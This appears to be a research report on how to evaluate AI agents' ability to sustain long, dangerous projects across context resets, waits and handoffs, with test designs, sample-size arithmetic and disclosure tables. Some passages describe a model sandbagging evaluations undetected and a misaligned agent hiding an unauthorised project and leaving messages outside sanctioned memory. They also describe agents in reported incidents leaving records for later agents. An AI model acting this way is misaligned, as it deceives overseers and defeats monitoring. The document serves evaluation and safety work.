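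An agent can also fail because of the test's instructions. METR points out that a person who expects to work for a week will choose a different strategy from one who expects to work for a day, and suggests telling both people and agents their budgets. By the same logic, an agent that doesn't know its context will be cleared has little reason to write careful notes, but a real attacker would tell it about the clearing.

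A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It was following adversarial instructions, so this doesn't show that it does the same in ordinary tests. But it gives assessors another reason not to treat failure as proof of inability, particularly in long projects, where an agent has many chances to pretend to forget.

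### Three kinds of attacker

| Threat model | Who normally keeps the project going | Could persistence be the deciding constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs an agent | The person, with help from the agent's notes | Sometimes, if the person lacks expertise or runs many projects |
| An agent acts alone | The agent and its harness | Yes, once it can perform the individual steps |
| A skilled team delegates parts | The team | Rarely, unless a delegated part is itself a long project |

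When a person directs an agent, assessors need to know what the two can do together. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should measure how much AI increases a user's ability to cause harm. An agent that forgets earlier work may still increase that ability a great deal if the user can remind it of everything important.

A beginner is less likely to be able to make up for an agent's lack of memory. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Someone with that background can remember that an experiment failed last week but may not know which details of the failure matter today. An agent that had kept those details could give better advice, so an assessment meant to cover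 weeks of work should probably include memory.

Persistence matters most when an agent acts alone, because nobody is there to remind it what to do next. The agent might be following the instructions of an attacker who has gone away, or pursuing a harmful goal that nobody gave it.

Loss of state matters less to an unattended attacker that has many targets and doesn't care which ones succumb. Across fifty independent projects, a drop in the success rate from 0.33 to 0.18 would reduce the expected number of successes from about 16 to about 9, which is still a large number. If the attacker has one particular target, the same loss of state nearly halves its only chance of success.

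A misaligned agent inside a company has to keep its project hidden. It may have excellent memory for its assigned work, but notes about an unauthorised project could expose it. An ordinary persistence test would therefore overestimate its ability to continue in secret. A test that allowed only the official memory could underestimate that ability, since agents may find other places to leave messages.

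A skilled team has the least need for a persistent agent. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. Such a team can keep its own records but lacks the specialist's expertise, so assessments should usually test the model's expertise before its persistence.

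A delegated part of a project can still be long enough that the agent needs persistence. If a team asks an agent to spend two weeks on a design problem, the agent has to remember which designs it has rejected and report its results accurately when it hands the work back. If the team has to check every finding, as GTG-1002's operators did, it gains less from delegating.

In all three cases, persistence is decisive only if the agent can already perform the steps, the attacker has no affordable way to keep the project's state for the agent, and the project depends on something the agent can't easily rediscover, such as a promise somebody made two weeks earlier.

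### Where evaluators and developers stand

The evaluators have written more about computing budgets than about persistence. AISI argues that if an agent's score is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. It wants evaluators to report how performance changes with the budget, and it is trying to identify the smallest budget that gives an informative result. AISI doesn't discuss waits or handoffs in this argument.

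In a review of ways to measure agents, METR similarly says that a score at one level of spending is enough if performance levels off early, but is less useful if performance keeps rising. METR mostly avoids recommending particular measures and doesn't cover memory between sessions. It notes that the same measures can apply to a person and an agent working together, which would suit the first threat model in the table.

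Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety as longer reasoning, better harnesses and groups of agents improve performance. He proposes measuring performance across a range of computing budgets and updating preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

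Brown's proposal would correct an important weakness in current tests, and its larger computing budgets would allow for more context resets. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of persistence. The boiler project needed very little work, so a test could use a thousand times as much computing without including the project's main difficulty. Developers could follow Brown's advice in full and still know little about how agents handle waits.

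The developers' safety frameworks allow for persistence but give it little attention. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI tie decisions about deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds that evaluations inform. Google DeepMind's argument for proxy tasks, in its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, could also apply to very long tests.

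Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has been in effect since July 2026. Its four capability thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None mentions memory or project length, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. Some still imply persistence. For example, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers would have to carry projects through many weeks.

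Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it could add persistence tests without changing its policy. These tests would be most relevant to its arguments about misaligned AI. Anthropic accepts that a developer may at first rely heavily on a model's limited capabilities to argue that the model won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. If poor persistence is one of those limits, the developer should have evidence of it.

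OpenAI comes closest to naming persistence as a separate concern. The *Preparedness Framework* defines Long-range Autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The sequence must be sufficient to realise one of the framework's "High" threats. OpenAI lists this as a Research Category, which means it promises to study the capability but sets no threshold for it. In April 2025, the company said the threat models were not mature enough for anything stricter.

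They are more mature now. The espionage campaigns and the July incidents make the threat much more concrete, though they don't show how well a single agent would manage a three-week project.

Constantin reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold to assess Astra in September. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach in three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI could use the rewrite to give Long-range Autonomy its own threshold, which would require the company to decide how long an agent must keep a project going and how much help it may receive.

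## How can persistence be tested without running every test for weeks?

Much of a three-week project is waiting, which an assessor can skip. In the simulated intrusion, persistence is hard because of the 30 boundaries between sessions, and a harness can, within seconds, clear an agent's context or move a simulated clock forward four days. Researchers have tried most of the necessary techniques separately, mainly on ordinary software and office tasks, but combining them in one dangerous-capability test is still a proposal.

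### Forcing resets at set points

The simplest design adds resets to an existing test. Before the runs begin, the assessor decides when the resets will happen, for example after every 5 million tokens or whenever the agent completes a stage. At each point, the harness lets the agent write notes, clears its context and starts a new session with the same files. A second set of runs uses the same model, tools and instructions but has no resets. At an equal token budget:

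loss from resets = success rate without resets − success rate with resets

If agents finish the project in 60% of runs without resets and 45% of runs with resets, the resets lower the completion rate by 15 percentage points. In a long run without resets, the harness will still have to compact the agent's context, so the difference measures how much worse a full reset is than compaction.

Comparing agents on equal token budgets can hide part of the loss caused by resets. An agent rereads its whole context at every call, so frequent resets reduce the number of tokens it processes per call. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, as in the earlier calculation, an agent that fills its context to 130,000 tokens processes about 66,000 tokens per call on average. Resetting it every 32 calls halves that to 33,000, so the same budget allows twice as many calls. Assessors should therefore also report the number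 of calls, and ideally repeat the comparison with equal numbers of calls.

A test should include resets both at the end of a stage and in the middle of an action, because the timing of an interruption mattered a lot in *CompAct-Bench*.

A reset can also improve a measure that has little to do with success. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes a small experiment that gave coding agents a fresh context partway through but kept their workspace, including any wrong edits. The fresh context improved a measure of interface failures by 90 points, but the agents solved no more tasks and cost more to run.

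*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) uses a shorter test. An agent has 24 turns to complete ten planning tasks with hidden constraints, and sees either its full history or only the most recent part. In some runs, it also sees a statement of the current state. The turn limit matters because an agent with spare turns can rediscover a lost constraint without lowering its completion score.

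### Starting a fresh agent from another run's notes

To test a handoff, an assessor stops an agent partway through a task, saves its files, and gives copies to several new agents, each with a different record of the earlier work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, did this with 75 software tasks, stopping the first agent at points such as its first edit to create 181 handoffs. The new agents received the files alone or with a full event log, a summary or structured notes.

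Any of these records shortened the new agent's work, reducing the median number of actions and observations by 20% to 59% compared with files alone. Success rates rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the record. This design isolates what the record adds to the files, but the overall success rate can be misleading because in 61 of the 181 handoffs the first agent had already solved the task, and its successor only had to avoid breaking anything. In the 110 cases that needed finishing, successors with only the files succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for those with the best type of record.

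A model that takes over a task doesn't always do better with more of the previous model's history. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model during coding tasks. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 67.5% of tasks when it inherited the full history of the weaker model, Luna, but 79.7% when it inherited only Luna's edited files. When Luna took over from Sol, it did better with Sol's history. Testing one pair of models could therefore mislead us about handoffs in general.

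Ganz and colleagues also included a control in which the stronger model discarded the earlier work and started again. For their Claude models, starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full history. Without such a control, an assessor might credit an agent with taking over a project when it had redone the work.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, kept the short handoffs in their study to the same length, so that a longer one couldn't win just by containing more. Across 739 synthetic tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement this often:

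| What the new agent received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| The most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| Structured notes | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The jump in the last row suggests that working out the current state is difficult even with the whole history available. A capability assessment could include a similar condition to estimate how well an agent would do with nearly perfect records.

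Any test that starts partway through a task has a selection problem. Agents tend to reach late stages on easier tasks, so a better agent may look worse if it also reaches them on harder ones. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) avoids this by counting runs that never reach the handoff as failures in the overall result. It separately compares how well different agents finish from copies of the same state. In one of its comparisons, dropping the runs that never reached the handoff reversed the direction of the result, although the new estimate was very uncertain.

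### Simulating a clock with delayed replies

To test waiting, the harness can keep a simulated clock and a list of scheduled events. When the agent decides to wait, the harness stops it, moves the clock to the next event or the agent's own deadline, makes every change due by then, and restarts the agent with the new date. Some replies should arrive late or incomplete, and others not at all. This isolates the agent's ability to keep track of what it is waiting for and when to stop waiting.

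Vending-Bench simulates time. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) runs in real time but keeps the tasks short. Its 100 tasks take place on ten imitation websites, where scripted events unfold over 10 minutes, or 40 minutes at a slower setting. In 20 of the tasks, the event the agent is waiting for never happens, which catches agents that simply announce success near the end.

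In the 40-minute version, GPT-5.4 completed 69% of tasks when it had a tool that resumed work once a stated condition was met. With a tool that only paused for a set time, it completed 56%, and the median cost rose from $0.48 to $4.65. Most failures with the pause-only tool came from giving up too early. An assessor who tried only the pause-only tool could have blamed the model for a weakness that a better harness would reduce.

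SentinelBench comes close to the missing test of waiting, but the agent keeps its context throughout, so it doesn't have to recover its project state when it resumes. Maldaner and colleagues also acknowledge that the timing of events is artificial.

Skipping time creates two problems. File dates, logs and emails have to match the simulated clock, or the agent may notice that a supposed four-day wait took eight seconds. Also, only the changes the assessor thought to script happen during a skipped wait. Assessors could check for these problems by running a few projects in real time. If agents fail much more often in those, the compressed version has probably left out something important.

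### Changing facts between sessions

Between sessions, an assessor can also change something that the agent's notes describe, such as the location of a file, and compare the results with matched runs in which it stays the same. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for web tasks, running each one with and without a single change and measuring the fall in score.

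That benchmark's scoring would also suit a persistence test. It specifies what the agent must produce and what it must leave alone, so an agent fails if it marks the right emails as read but also changes another message. A test of the simulated intrusion could use the same rule to detect when an agent forgets which machines are out of bounds.

If an agent's score falls after a fact changes, the agent may have trusted an old note, or the change may have made the project harder. Zhu and colleagues deal with a similar problem by also asking about facts that never changed, in the same form as those that did. For a whole project, the assessor could add runs in which the new fact is true from the start. If agents succeed in those runs but fail when the fact changes midway, outdated information is the more likely cause.

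### Removing the memory tool

Evaluators can also compare the agent's success with and without its notes and memory search, leaving its working files in place both times. The difference shows how much the memory contributes. If there is hardly any difference, the agent may be good at recovering state from the files, or the task may never have needed memory.

The assessor should check for that second possibility before the main runs. Li and colleagues tested whether models could do candidate tasks without the earlier history, and whether they could do them with enough information. Only 739 of the 1,130 tasks passed this screening.

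An agent without a memory tool may still leave records elsewhere, as agents did in the July incidents, so assessors need to look for such records before describing a run as memoryless.

### Starting from a later milestone

An assessor can save even more time by preparing the state that an agent would reach after ten steps, for instance, and starting the test there. This shows whether the agent has the skills for the later steps, even if it rarely gets that far alone. Assessors already use this method for dangerous capabilities. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, has a track that gives the agent an initial foothold in a network and measures what it can do next.

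The prepared state usually lacks the messy notes and partly fulfilled commitments that an agent would have accumulated by then. Starting from states saved during real runs would preserve more of them. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, also warn that success rates from prepared states may not apply to the states an agent reaches on its own. They cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

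Persistence also changes how much risk milestone results imply. Suppose a project has four milestones, and the agent gets 40 attempts, each with a 5% chance of passing the current milestone. If it has to start over after every failure, it completes the project about 0.02% of the time. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in the 40 attempts, which happens about 14% of the time.

The same applies to a record with no successes. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs from each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated, at 97.5% confidence, that these failures support a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones if a failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never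 rises above the rate in the test, which would be false for an agent that learns from its failures.

### How many runs are enough?

Measuring the loss from resets takes far more runs than most agent tests include. Suppose the true success rates are 60% without resets and 45% with them. An assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of runs needed in each arm of the experiment is approximately:

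n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

The whole comparison therefore takes about 340 runs. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% would take only about 40 runs per arm, but detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take more than 1,500 per arm.

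Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Claude Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was three successes in ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level. Such a result can show that a model is able to finish a range, but it can't measure a moderate drop in success rate caused by context resets.

At $10 a run, the average in AISI's tests with 50 million tokens, 340 runs would cost $3,400. At $168 a run, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra solution to Zero Energy, they would cost about $57,000. A large AI company could afford that for an important model, but probably not for every model and every design.

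Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The assessor saves a run just before a reset and continues it twice, once with its context intact and once without. Suppose only the intact copy succeeds in 20% of pairs, only the reset copy succeeds in 5%, and both copies have the same outcome in the rest. About 85 pairs would then be enough to detect the difference, and the work before the reset is done only once per pair. Pairing works best for testing a single reset, because the two copies soon end up in different situations.

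### Getting more from each run

Partial credit gives more information about a long run than a single pass or fail. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a cyber benchmark that gives separate credit for reaching one, two and three targets in order. Between 24.5% and 47.0% of runs that reached the first target failed at a later one. An assessor testing persistence could use the same kind of record to see whether agents tend to stop soon after context resets.

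However, partial credit can make an unreliable agent look close to succeeding. With structured notes, GPT-5.4 met an average of 93% of the requirements in Li and colleagues' tasks, but all of them in only 52% of tasks. In an intrusion, missing one requirement might make the whole project fail. Assessors should therefore report how often agents complete the whole task, as well as partial credit.

Forecasting could reduce the need to run tests with large token budgets. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to success on its cyber tasks. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so a simple forecast for 100 million tokens would be about 35%. AISI suggests that evaluators may need methods like this, but a forecast will be too high if the model's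 performance levels off.

Forecasting the effect of many resets from a few is riskier. If a short test suggests that an agent has between a 97% and a 99% chance of getting through each boundary, its chance of surviving 30 boundaries is between 40% and 74%, even before allowing for the clustering of losses. Using more tokens in the short test won't help much unless the agent also crosses more boundaries.

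Irregular's measure of cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, can help an assessor choose a budget. As the budget grows, this cost tends to fall because more runs succeed, then rise because agents spend the extra tokens on hopeless runs. The measure can also show how much resets would raise an attacker's costs. If each run costs $10 and resets cut the success rate from 60% to 45%, the cost per success rises from about $17 to $22. The budget with the lowest cost per success may not reveal the most capability, so it is less suitable for ruling a capability out.

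### Stopping early with optstop

AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that stops an evaluation when further runs would add little. Its guide, *Optimal stopping*, explains that evaluators usually fix the number of repetitions in advance, even though some results become clear much sooner than others. As results arrive, the tool updates its estimate of the success rate for individual tasks and groups of tasks. It also tracks the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true rate.

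Sampling stops when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. The second rule covers cases where reaching the target precision would take an impractical number of runs. Otherwise, the evaluation continues to its planned end. A single rare success may be the most important result in a dangerous-capability test, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is to avoid stopping too early.

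Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks repeated ten times. The tool would have avoided 57% to 97% of the runs, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average. The reduction in runs was largest for scores on a continuous scale (93% to 97%) and smaller for pass-or-fail scores (59% to 84%).

A persistence test would probably save less. Pilditch used public benchmarks such as MATH, which have many short tasks, and notes that smaller designs leave less room for stopping early. Pilditch's target was an interval 5 percentage points wide. With independent pass-or-fail runs and a success rate near 50%, reaching that width would take about 1,900 runs, far more than the 170 in each arm above. An assessor would need to set a looser target or rely on the second rule. The tool can reduce the number of runs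 but can't shorten a three-week run.

AISI recommends trying optstop on finished results first, then letting it report possible savings during a full evaluation, and only then allowing it to stop runs. The tasks also need to run in random order, because if the easiest came first, the tool could stop before the agent reached the hard ones.

### What transcripts reveal about failures

A success rate doesn't show whether a failed agent lost some project state, lacked a necessary skill or refused to continue. Transcripts can help tell these apart.

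AISI examined 6,390 transcripts in which nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Staff read a sample of failures, then measured the length and tool use of every transcript. Finally, they searched for telling phrases and had a language model label messages from some of the tasks. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score was poor evidence that it lacked the skills. It mostly refused by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers.

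Other models tried for a while and then gave up, with long messages that summarised their progress or said goodbye. A new session may have no record that the previous one gave up, so a reset could restart the work and unexpectedly raise the success rate, distorting a persistence test. Evaluators would have to read the transcripts to see that the reset had got the model working again after it gave up, rather than tested its memory.

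The assessor can diagnose a failure by finding the first action that went wrong and checking whether the agent had the information it needed. If it didn't, the assessor can restart the run just before that action and supply the missing information. If the agent then succeeds in most repeats, lost state is the likely cause. If it still fails, the transcript may show whether it tried the step and couldn't do it or declined to do it. This extends Zhu and colleagues' method from wrong answers to wrong actions.

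Transcripts also reveal rare errors that are easy to miss in averages. Li and colleagues checked 114 cases in which structured notes clearly recorded that an earlier agent had updated an address. In two of them, the new agent updated it again.

Automated analysis makes mistakes too. The language model in AISI's study labelled one message at a time, so it could have missed a contradiction between two sessions. People should check a sample of automated labels, particularly when the assessor plans to use them to explain a low score.

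### Validity and containment

Testing with both a basic harness and the best one available would show how much the loss from resets depends on the harness. A limit on elapsed time can also distort the comparison. If agents with resets spend an extra hour reading notes, the limit may stop them earlier in the task than agents without resets, even when their token budgets are equal.

Notes can give the agent help it wouldn't have in a real project. For some of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model that prepared the structured notes had access to the names of the fields the final answer would need. The length limit had also cut text from some of the prose summaries used for comparison. When the researchers removed the affected tasks, the advantage of structured notes over summaries fell from 5.4 points to 3.0.

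Notes can also carry a model's suspicion that it is being tested from one session to the next. AISI's simulated attacks showed that results are hard to interpret when a model suspects a test. In a project with 31 sessions, one remark that the company looks fake could influence every later session. Assessors can search the notes for such remarks and report how common they are. Deleting them would alter the project state under test, but assessors could run a few copies of the project with and without the remark to see whether it affects the results.

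A persistence test deliberately gives a capable agent somewhere to keep information, so containment matters more than usual. Assessors need to know every place where the agent can leave data, keep those places separate from the internet and from other runs, and clear them afterwards. Monitoring has to continue during waits, and staff must be able to stop everything quickly. Runs also need to be kept separate because the sample-size calculation assumes they are independent. In the July incidents they were not, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

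### What to disclose

AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and some organisations already do. Reports of persistence tests also need to state how often the agent resumed work and whether a person helped, because a 45% success rate could come from an agent that resumed alone 30 times or from one that a person briefed every morning.

| Item | What to disclose |
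|---|---|
| Harness | Its version, what it restores after a reset, what restarts the agent after a wait, and whether the agent knew that resets were coming |
| Memory | What the agent could save and search, who wrote the notes, and whether a complete log was available |
| Number of resets | Full resets and compactions counted separately, with their timing |
| Elapsed time | Real time, simulated time and the hours the agent spent working |
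| Human help | Who helped, for how long and with what information, including approvals and restarts |
| Budget | Tokens, calls and cost per run, the number of runs in each arm, and how many runs hit a limit |
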